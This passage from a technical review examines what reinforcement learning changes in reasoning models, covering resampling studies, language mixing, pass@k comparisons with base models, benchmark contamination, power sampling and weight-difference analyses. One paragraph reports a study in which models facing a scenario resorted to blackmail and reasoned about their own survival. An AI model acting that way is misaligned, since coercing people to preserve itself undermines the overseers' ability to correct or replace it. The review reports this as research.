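Across 20 reasoning texts, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had more effect than those that did calculations. The sample is small because the method is expensive. The texts averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so resampling at every sentence requires generating about 288,000 continuations, or very roughly 600 million tokens. At the speed of the 32B Olmo run, that would take about 2,200 GPU-hours and cost $4,400, though a 14B model should be faster.

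In a larger follow-up on Qwen3 models, *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) replace KL divergence with the advantage of each step, which is the probability that the model reaches its original answer after the step minus the probability before it. They point out that KL divergence also counts shifts between two wrong answers and does not show whether a step moved the model towards or away from its final answer. They estimate each step's advantage from 50 continuations, whereas GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

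With Qwen3-1.7B's thinking mode off, only 1.8% of steps changed its probability of reaching the final answer by more than 10 percentage points, and the share was even lower with thinking on. The wording of a step was also a poor predictor of its effect. In one geometry solution, two similar sentences both began by raising a possible mistake. One had no effect, while the other uncovered a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. Language models did poorly at identifying the important steps from the text alone. This limits what the labels in *Thoughtology* can show, since a round of reconsideration that looks like rumination may be useless or may correct the answer.

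Du and colleagues also found that thinking mode raised the share of responses already likely to succeed at the first step from 24% to 61%. They conclude that thinking helps mainly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". The measurement does not quite support this, because each continuation from the first step includes all the later reasoning. A high success rate from that step means that the model reliably reaches the right answer by reasoning, not that it already has the answer.

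Resampling can also test the reasons a model gives for its actions. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models, including an updated R1, in a scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail. The models' reasoning often included statements about their own survival. Removing these statements hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail, while removing sentences in which they planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

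The same study casts doubt on a simpler technique, inserting a handwritten sentence into the model's reasoning. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect on average. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced at that point had a much larger effect, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. An experiment in which a handwritten edit changes nothing may therefore show only that the model ignores text it would not have written.

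Macar and colleagues then returned to hints, using 40 questions on which a hint had swayed R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. For each question, they chose a reasoning text that never mentioned the hint. They copied longer and longer openings of this text, adding a sentence at a time, into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish. The more text they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small decisions in the reasoning, which helps explain why a reader would struggle to notice its effect.

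None of this work directly measures an effect of RL. *Thought Anchors* mainly uses R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and Du and colleagues resampled small Qwen3 models. All of these models are distilled.

### Rival explanations for a behaviour

Many papers also suggest that RL caused what they observed. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention hints much more often than ordinary models, and hypothesised that rule-based rewards encourage this. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) found that distilled models depend more than other models on their written reasoning. It suggested two causes other than RL on correct answers: the worked solutions in their training data, and the absence of later training on human preferences. Both explanations are plausible, but a test of finished models cannot show which explanation is right unless it rules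 out some of the alternatives.

Language mixing is a good case for trying this, because researchers have measured it in several related models. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, gave models Chinese and English versions of 500 mathematics problems and counted switches between the two languages. English prompts produced almost none. The results for Chinese prompts were:

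| Model | Training after the base model | Problems with a switch | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT, RL on human preferences | 8.8% | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes RLVR | 77.4% | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 29.2% | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL only | 10.9% | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT, then RL | 27.1% | 0.38% |
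| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT only | 21.2% | 0.24% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT only | 23.6% | 0.31% |

(The count of tokens leaves out formulas and other text that belongs to neither language.)

Li and colleagues conclude that RLVR is the critical stage. At least six causes could be at work, and the table excludes few of them:

| Possible cause | How it could produce mixing | What the results show |
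|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Web pages mix languages | Still possible: the Qwen base model already mixes |
| Reasoning in mid-training | Worked solutions are mostly in English | Inseparable from pretraining, since both shaped the base model |
| SFT on reasoning | The examples mix languages or favour English | Still possible for R1 and QwQ-32B |
| Distillation | The model copies a teacher that mixes | Enough to explain the distilled models, but not R1-Zero, which had no teacher |
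| RL | Mixed answers are more often correct, so training reinforces them | Unnecessary in a model's own training: the distilled models mix without it |
| Decoding settings | The way the program picks tokens favours or suppresses switches | Still possible |

R1-Zero, as the zero-RL model, should provide the strongest evidence that RL causes language switching. Yet it switched languages on fewer problems than R1, which DeepSeek-AI had rewarded for keeping to one language. This result also contradicts DeepSeek-AI's description of R1-Zero as prone to mixing languages. Li and colleagues suspect the cause is their use of greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and so never samples a less likely switch. The comparison also depends on the measure, because R1-Zero wrote a larger share of its text in the other language than R1 did. By that measure, the Qwen base model, which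 had no RL training, mixed more than any model except QwQ-32B-Preview.

The comparison does show that mixing can exist before post-training and that a model can acquire it by imitation alone. The high figure for QwQ-32B-Preview suggests that something in its later training greatly increased mixing, but Alibaba has not released the checkpoints that would show whether this was RL. Li and colleagues have better evidence on RL because they compared checkpoints from an RL run on another model and found that mixing increased as training went on.

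They also tested whether mixing languages helps. When they blocked English tokens, so that QwQ-32B-Preview had to answer Chinese problems entirely in Chinese, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, but the same restriction improved accuracy on problems from the Chinese college entrance exam. Part of the loss in the first test may come from making the model produce text it would not normally write, which *Thought Branches* found to be a problem with handwritten edits. Even if mixing helps the finished model, RL may not have selected it for that reason.

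### Comparing RL-trained models with distilled ones and with other families

If a distilled model shows a behaviour, RL on its own weights is not needed to produce it. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), for example, studies how models interpret words such as "some" and "or". People usually take "some" to mean "not all", though logically it allows for all. The paper reports that models read such words more literally when they think before answering. Turning on thinking lowered one of its measures by 37 points in the distilled Qwen3-4B and by 51 in Qwen3-32B, which was trained with RL. Each model's weights were the same with thinking on and off, so writing out the reasoning must account for the change within each model. The 4B result shows that the effect does not require RL on the model's own weights.

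A difference in behaviour between a teacher and its student is harder to interpret, because the student may simply have learned badly. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied answers that repeat the same passage over and over. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers to AIME problems, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. When the researchers had the teacher continue one of the student's answers from just before the loop began, the teacher made progress. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, largely removed the loops. Someone who tested only the student, at one setting, might have blamed RL for a fault that came from imperfect imitation and the decoding method.

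A good comparison also keeps the base model the same. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) compares three models that share a 32B Qwen base: an ordinary instruction-tuned model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and a Nemotron model that the paper describes as RL-trained. This removes differences in pretraining, but not in the data and length of later training. In a similar comparison, *ReJump* (2025) found that QwQ-32B explored and checked its work more than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, but the paper calls the comparison "not strictly controlled" because of these remaining differences. QwQ had also gone through SFT before RL. In tests of internal mechanisms, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found that QwQ resembled distilled models more than models trained by RL alone.

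Comparisons between families are weaker still, because almost everything about the models differs. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studied three distilled models and one RL-trained model, gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI had also taught gpt-oss to reason about safety rules, first by SFT and then by RL, so if it refuses requests differently, RL on mathematics or code is an unlikely explanation. Young's results have the same limitation. QwQ-32B and Olmo 3.1 Think, which both have 32 billion parameters, acknowledged hints in 56.3% and 81.0% of cases respectively. Young takes such gaps as a sign that training matters more than size. That may be right, but the two models have different pretraining data, SFT examples and rewards, and the test can't show which of these caused the gap.

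A single RL-trained model that lacks a behaviour, such as gpt-oss with its short reasoning, is enough to refute the claim that RL always produces it. Agreement between model families is less conclusive evidence for such a claim, because developers often train on similar web text and on one another's outputs.

Tests of finished models can establish that a behaviour exists, estimate how common it is under stated conditions, and identify what triggers it. For example, they can support the claim that a hosted version of R1, with greedy decoding, acknowledged about three quarters of the explicit hints that changed its answers, according to one judge. They don't show whether R1 acknowledged such hints more or less often before RL. For most open-weight models, the only earlier version that could help answer that kind of question is the base model.

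## Comparing the answers of a finished model and its base model

Researchers give the same problems to a finished model and the base model it was trained from, and attribute differences in their answers to the training in between. For a zero-RL model, that training was RL alone.

Comparing the two models' answers sometimes quickly corrects a claim about RL. DeepSeek-AI reported an "aha moment" during R1-Zero's training, which Marjanović and colleagues describe as the emergence of an ability to reconsider earlier steps. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained. The base model already wrote phrases such as "Wait, I'm overthinking". R1-Zero reconsidered its work more often, so RL strengthened an existing behavior, but the extra reconsideration did not necessarily make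 its answers more accurate.

The effect of RL on accuracy is harder to interpret. When each model gets one attempt, the RL-trained model usually scores higher. It may have gained abilities the base model lacked, or become reliable at things the base model could already do occasionally.

### Measuring success over many attempts

A single attempt can't distinguish a problem that the base model solves once in a hundred tries from one that it never solves. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Sampling exactly k answers to each problem would give noisy results, so they usually sample a larger number n, count the correct answers c, and calculate:

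$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of sets of k answers, drawn from the n answers, that contain no correct answer. For example, if 3 of 256 answers are correct, pass@64 is 58%. The score on a benchmark is the average pass@k over its problems.

Suppose that a base model answers every problem correctly 5% of the time. RL turns it into a model that is right 90% of the time on four fifths of the problems and never right on the rest. The base model's pass@k is 1 − 0.95^k, and the RL model's is 0.8 × (1 − 0.1^k):

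| k | Base model | RL model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 72% |
| 2 | 10% | 79% |
| 16 | 56% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 64 | 96% | 80% |

The curves cross at k = 32. RL has made the model far more useful when it gets only one attempt, but it solves only problems the base model could already solve, and it no longer solves a fifth of those.

A model that fails a problem 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1% on it, so testing can't show that a model never solves a problem. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it can solve with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this set includes almost every problem, because a language model gives every token some probability and would eventually write any solution. Many tests discard the least probable tokens, which makes some solutions impossible,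 but then the boundary depends on the sampling settings. A claim that RL added an ability therefore needs a stated number of attempts.

### The evidence that RL mainly improves reliability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such crossings in real models. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B with versions that another team had trained by zero-RL. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem on six benchmarks, ranging from school arithmetic to AIME 2024. The RL models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Two stronger zero-RL models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, started nearly 30 points ahead of their bases on AIME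 2024 but also fell behind as k grew. Tests on code and on problems with images showed the same pattern.

Models also solved mostly the same problems before and after RL training. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its zero-RL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, a starting model solved 23 and its RL-trained version solved 20, all but one of which the starting model had also solved.

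Yue and colleagues go further and argue that the RL model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model, because the base model assigns high probability to the RL model's answers. This evidence is weaker because it comes from two problems and the measure averages over all the tokens in an answer, so a few improbable but decisive tokens would hardly change it.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on part of the Omni-MATH benchmark, and tested it on the remaining 821 problems and on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

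| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps of GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 450 steps of GRPO | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, pass@1 had more than doubled and pass@256 had barely changed. By step 450, the model had lost about 5 points of pass@256 on Omni-MATH, or about 43 problems. These figures support the view that RL mainly improves reliability, but they don't show that the base model always scores higher at large k. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms. All six produced a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on MATH-500, and three did on the Omni-MATH test problems.

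### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would have a pass@1024 of about 64%. Language models don't guess like this, but one correct final answer in 1,024 attempts is still poor evidence that a model can solve the problem.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an answer as correct only if its reasoning was also correct. They compared DAPO-Qwen-32B with its base, Qwen2.5-32B, and had a distilled 8B model check each piece of reasoning several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the RL model stayed ahead on the stricter measure on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The two models differed little on MATH-500, and RL did not improve results on Minerva, which contains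 many physics problems unlike those in the training data.

Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading some of the reasoning themselves, on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Human readers are probably better judges than an 8B model, which may also mark a base model down for skipping steps. But the AIME check covers only a few problems and a smaller model than the one Wen and colleagues tested, so guesses may still explain much of the base model's recovery in their test.

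Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the final answer can improve the reasoning. Let p be the share of rollouts with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the expected GRPO advantages in a large group are:

$$\text{correct reasoning: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{flawed reasoning: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

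With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, these come to about +0.97 and −0.24. Training therefore favours correct reasoning on average, although it also rewards individual lucky guesses. The argument holds only if some rollouts already contain correct reasoning. It explains how RL makes sound solutions more common, which is compatible with the view that RL adds no new ability.

### Test questions in Qwen2.5's training data

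A base model may also find the right answer because it has seen the problem before. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each question and checked how often they reproduced the rest word for word:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
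| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. The two newest benchmarks were released after Qwen2.5, and the model shows no sign of having memorized their questions.

Contamination can distort the comparison in both directions. The base model may produce a memorized solution once in several hundred samples, which makes RL look as if it added nothing. RL can also make the model recall that solution more often on its first attempt, which makes the gain at k = 1 look like better reasoning. Wen and colleagues found the widest gap between the two models on AIME 2025, as would be expected if memorization had helped the base model on older tests.

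Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by generating new arithmetic questions and running RL on them. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved beyond what they treat as the base model's ceiling. On MATH-500, they estimate this ceiling with pass@16. Sixteen attempts are too few to settle the dispute, since many of Yue and colleagues' curves crossed only with more attempts.

The training data of later models may also include test questions. Alibaba released Qwen3 after AIME 2025 took place and has not published the model's training data, so nobody outside the company can check whether it includes those questions.

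### Getting more out of the base model

The measured gain from RL also depends on how well the researchers prompt the base model. Most put the question inside a template, a fixed text that tells the model to reason and to mark its final answer. Liu and colleagues tested several prompts on two Qwen2.5 base models. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
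|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's template for R1-Zero | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Qwen's own template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| The question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" suggests that Alibaba may have trained the Qwen2.5 models on questions followed directly by answers, so that adding a template makes their answers worse. After RL, the 1.5B model averaged about 40 with every template, provided that the training questions were suitable. A study would therefore report a gain of 32 points if it used DeepSeek's template, but 7 if it used the bare question. Most of the larger gain is ability that the template had suppressed in the base model. The best prompt also differs between models, because DeepSeek-V3-Base, unlike Qwen2.5, mostly fails to answer without a template.

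*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a newer base model, found that the quality and length of worked examples could also change scores substantially. On hard problems, examples can restrict how long the model reasons, so the model's developers leave them out and measure pass@k instead. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) raised the MATH-500 score of the Olmo 3 7B base model from 42% to 78% just by fixing the first two tokens of its answers. The released RL-Zero model scored 75%.

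Yue and colleagues gave each base model the prompt from its counterpart's RL training. This probably exaggerates RL's advantage at k = 1, because only the RL model had been trained with that prompt. The disadvantage makes it more striking that the base model caught up at large k.

Decoding settings matter as much as prompts. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, compared four ways of getting answers to MATH-500, three of which use only the original model:

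| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 49.8 | 40.0 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 62.8 | 47.8 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 70.6 | 50.8 |
| RL with GRPO | 78.5 | 74.0 | 40.6 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, lowering the temperature alone produces two thirds of the apparent gain from RL. A fair test would therefore use the best temperature for each model and each k, because low temperatures help a single attempt but reduce the variety that pass@k depends on when k is large. Yue and colleagues checked part of this by raising the RL model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. The RL model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

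Karan and Du's method, power sampling, tests the reliability view directly. If RL only makes the base model's likeliest answers likelier, a sampling method should be able to do the same without training. Power sampling raises the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power and samples in proportion to the result. Low-temperature sampling does this separately for each token, which can favour different answers. Suppose a model starts one solution 40% of the time and always finishes it the same way. The other 60% of the time, it starts differently and goes on to one of three solutions, each equally likely. With a power of two for simplicity, low temperature gives the first start a weight of 0.16 and the second 0.36, so it favours the second. Power sampling squares the probabilities of the complete solutions, which gives 0.16 for the first start and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 for the second, so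 it favours the first.

Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate this distribution:

1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program keeps the old or the new version, with odds that depend on the probabilities the base model assigns to them.
4. After ten such attempts, the model moves on to the next block.

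The method never uses the correct answer, and it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. It came close to GRPO on both Qwen models. It beat GRPO on Phi-3.5, but GRPO training had barely improved that model's mathematics and had made its code worse, so beating it there is weak evidence for the method. The Qwen results come from a benchmark that Wu and colleagues found to be contaminated, and a method that favours highly probable text might be especially good at retrieving memorized solutions. The GRPO model's answers were also short, averaging 671 tokens against 600 for the base model, so this run had not produced the long reasoning that R1-Zero is known for.

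A later test on newer models was much less favourable to power sampling. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from RL. On AIME problems, where the 4B RL model's answers averaged 6,504 tokens, power sampling gave no consistent gain over ordinary sampling, and more of its answers ended in repetition or without a result. The difference is partly because Zhang and colleagues measured the gain from a stronger baseline, sampling at a temperature of 0.6. But Karan and Du's method still recovers 61% to 70% of the Qwen models' gain when measured from those models' low-temperature results, so the baseline can't explain the whole difference. Making probable answers more probable can therefore explain much of the gain from a short RL run on familiar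 problems, but Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't explain gains on hard problems that need long solutions.

### The dispute in 2026

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey from February, calls the debate "fundamental and unresolved". Work since then has made the usual result for mathematics clearer. Zhang and colleagues sampled 512 answers to each of 120 AIME problems and obtained these pass@k scores:

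| k | Qwen3-4B, base | Qwen3-4B, RL | Qwen3-8B, base | Qwen3-8B, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 28.3 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 38.6 | 50.1 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 50.2 | 57.4 |
| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 58.1 | 60.6 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 68.3 | 66.8 |

At k = 256 the RL models no longer lead, but the base models are hardly ahead, and the scores include lucky guesses. Zhang and colleagues also built a hybrid that used the RL model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions, and otherwise sampled from the base model. For the 4B pair, the hybrid scored 67.5 at k = 256, significantly above the RL model. An RL model can therefore have learned useful choices that don't show up in its own pass@k because its answers have become too similar.

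Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary RL lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across five starting models, while their own method raised it by 9.8 points. In each of three rounds, their method identifies problems that the model rarely or never solves in 256 attempts, fine-tunes the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then applies RL. The teacher's solutions help the model solve some problems it previously couldn't, so those problems can produce the mixed rewards GRPO needs. Because the method includes supervised fine-tuning, the 9.8-point gain doesn't show what RL can do alone.

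The main remaining evidence that RL alone adds abilities comes from longer RL runs. According to Wen and colleagues, AceReason-Nemotron's developers found significant gains in pass@k up to k = 1,024, especially on recent programming problems, where lucky guesses are unlikely. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes thousands of RL steps, with the length limit raised in stages, on a model that had already learned from worked solutions. Accounts of another long run, ProRL, differ. Cai and colleagues cite it as evidence that RL expanded what the model could solve, while Wen and colleagues say that its developers saw new reasoning patterns but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k. Pass@k can also rise in a small model. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), Bangera and Gupta found that pass@256 on school arithmetic rose from 94.5% to 96.9% across the RL checkpoints of a 1B Olmo 2 model.

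An improvement from longer training does not by itself show that a model has gained a new ability. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), 2,000 further training steps raised a model's accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. The same study examined 29 arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed with greedy decoding but solved after RL. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples and was right in 23.5% of single attempts, so it could already solve most of them without many attempts.

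*KARL* (2026) reports a stronger effect for agents, which take many steps and use tools. After RL on search tasks, the trained model did better with two attempts than the starting model, GLM 4.5 Air, did with sixteen. The paper takes this as evidence that RL does more than improve reliability. But the same result appears in the worked example above, where RL added no ability. There, the RL model scores 79% at k = 2 and the base model scores 56% at k = 16. A convincing test would need many more attempts.

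The distinction between ability and reliability also becomes less clear in long tasks. If a task requires ten consecutive steps, a model that gets each step right 5% of the time will complete it about once in ten trillion attempts, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete it in 35% of attempts. RL could raise the per-step success rate this much without teaching the model any new step, yet the base model would fail any feasible pass@k test on the whole task.

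The best-supported conclusion is that RL runs of a few hundred steps on mathematics mostly make models more reliable, with little change in what they can solve in a few hundred attempts. It is still unclear whether much longer runs or agent training regularly expand what models can solve. The gain in reliability matters either way for predicting how a released model will behave, because users rarely sample 256 answers and usually have no program to pick out the right one.

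### Which released pairs isolate RL

All of this assumes that only RL separates the two models. For most well-known reasoning models, that is false:

| Earlier model | Later model | Training in between | Isolates RL? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 base models, Llama-3.1-8B | SimpleRL-Zoo models | RL | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero-7B | RL | Yes |
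| Qwen2.5-32B | DAPO-Qwen-32B | RL | Yes |
| Olmo 3 7B base | Olmo 3 RL-Zero | RL | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | CodeR1-Zero | RL | Yes, but does not start from a base model |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | DeepCoder-14B | RL | Yes, but does not start from a base model |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-R1 | SFT and RL | No |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | SFT and RL | No |
| Olmo 3 base | Olmo 3 Think | SFT, DPO and RL | No |
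| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SFT | No RL |

The last pair shows that SFT can make this comparison very misleading. Yue and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B outperformed Qwen2.5-Math-7B at every k they tested, because it had learned from a stronger model's solutions. If QwQ-32B beat Qwen2.5-32B at k = 1,024, that could likewise be due entirely to the SFT before its RL.

For their tests on code, Yue and colleagues used the CodeR1-Zero and DeepCoder pairs. In both pairs, RL started from a model that could already follow instructions or reason at length, so the results don't show what RL would do to a base model. The name CodeR1-Zero can wrongly suggest that its RL started from a base model.

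The results from zero-RL pairs also depend on the base model. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), whose models Yue and colleagues used, warns that Qwen2.5 models already follow instructions and reflect on their work because Alibaba pretrained them on so much synthetic text. It therefore also includes RL runs on Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek-Math models. Liu and colleagues found that RL hardly improved Llama-3.2-3B until they pretrained it further on mathematics.

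## Comparing weights and internal activity before and after training

Counting correct answers measures how much a model improved but reveals little about what changed inside it. When the weights from before and after training are both public, researchers can subtract one set from the other. They can also run both models on the same text and compare their predictions or internal activity at every token, or copy part of one model's internal activity into the other. Most of these methods use far less compute than an RL run.

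### Subtracting the weights

Most of a model's weights are in matrices, each of which converts one list of numbers into another. Subtracting a matrix before training from the same matrix after training gives the update, ΔW. The update can have millions of entries, so researchers often split it into simpler parts with a singular value decomposition (SVD):

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

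Each part detects one pattern in the input, v_i, and adds another pattern, u_i, to the output with strength σ_i. If a few parts have most of the strength, training made a narrow change. The rank of the update is the number of parts with nonzero strength.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports this rank for four models trained with RL or with preference methods such as DPO. In each model, the average rank of the updates was more than 99% of the maximum. This doesn't prove that the change was broad, because a very weak part of an update adds as much to the rank as a strong one. Rounding can also raise the rank, since it alters each weight separately.

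SVD can also identify the strongest patterns in the original weights and show how far training moved them. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Path Not Taken* that SFT rotated these patterns more than RL did, and that RL mostly changed weights outside them. They then used RL to train only some of the weights. Training only small weights outside the strongest patterns worked about as well as training all the weights, while training only the weights that make up those patterns gave the worst results.

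### The share of weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues are better known for a simpler measurement, the share of weights that training left unchanged. Between DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero, this share was 86.0%. Across ten pairs of models it ranged from 68.5% to 96.0%, compared with 6% to 15% for SFT. They also repeated two training runs with every weight frozen except those that had changed the first time. One was an RL run with a method called PRIME. The model from the repeated run scored 72.2 on MATH-500, compared with 69.8 for the original, and 90.5% of the two models' weights matched. They concluded that RL updates a small subnetwork and leaves the rest of the model effectively unchanged.

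Critics attribute much of this result to how computers store the weights. The released models use bf16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart. The training program usually keeps a more precise 32-bit copy and rounds it to bf16 whenever the model runs. If each step moves such a weight by 0.000001, a typical amount in RL, it takes about 61 steps in the same direction to change the rounded value.

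Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same bf16 value. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) reports a similar figure for Qwen3-1.7B, where only 0.4% to 0.5% of the bf16-rounded weights changed per step.

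Zhu and colleagues also criticise the counting method. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Near 0.001, neighbouring bf16 values are closer together than that, so a small weight could change and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues instead checked whether the stored values were identical:

| Before | After | Training in between | Weights unchanged |
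|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | RL on mathematics | 53.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL | Long RL run on mixed tasks | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Klear-Reasoner-8B | RL | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-14B-SFT | SFT | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-14B-RL | RL | 68.3% |

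The contrast between SFT and RL still holds under the stricter count. But when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, which makes each step larger, most of the previously unchanged weights changed too. The original finding therefore accurately describes the released files, but it does not show that RL generally leaves most weights unchanged.

A sparse update also does not prove that a model went through RL. Mukherjee and colleagues found sparse updates after DPO, and after SFT on a model's own quality-filtered answers. They suggest that updates are sparse when the training text is close to what the model would already write. Miahi and Belilovsky emphasise the small learning rates that RL needs to stay stable. Released SFT and RL models usually differ in both respects, so comparing them cannot show which factor matters more.

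### Comparing predictions token by token

Two models can read the same text and give their probabilities for the next token at every position. The KL divergence between them at one position is:

$$D_{KL}(p_{RL}\,\|\,p_{base}) = \sum_v p_{RL}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{RL}(v)}{p_{base}(v)}$$

Suppose RL raises the probability of one token from 14% to 65%, and treat all other tokens as a single alternative. The KL divergence is about 0.68, whereas a rise from 64% to 65% would give only 0.0002. A plot of the KL divergence at each token of an answer therefore spikes where RL changed the model's choices most.

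*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that compares each model's probabilities with the average of the two. The team took answers to AIME 2024 problems from two models that others had trained from Qwen2.5-32B with RL, then ran the base model on the same text. The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for the SimpleRL model and more than 83% for the stronger DAPO model. A model trained from the same base with SFT diverged from the base at many more positions.

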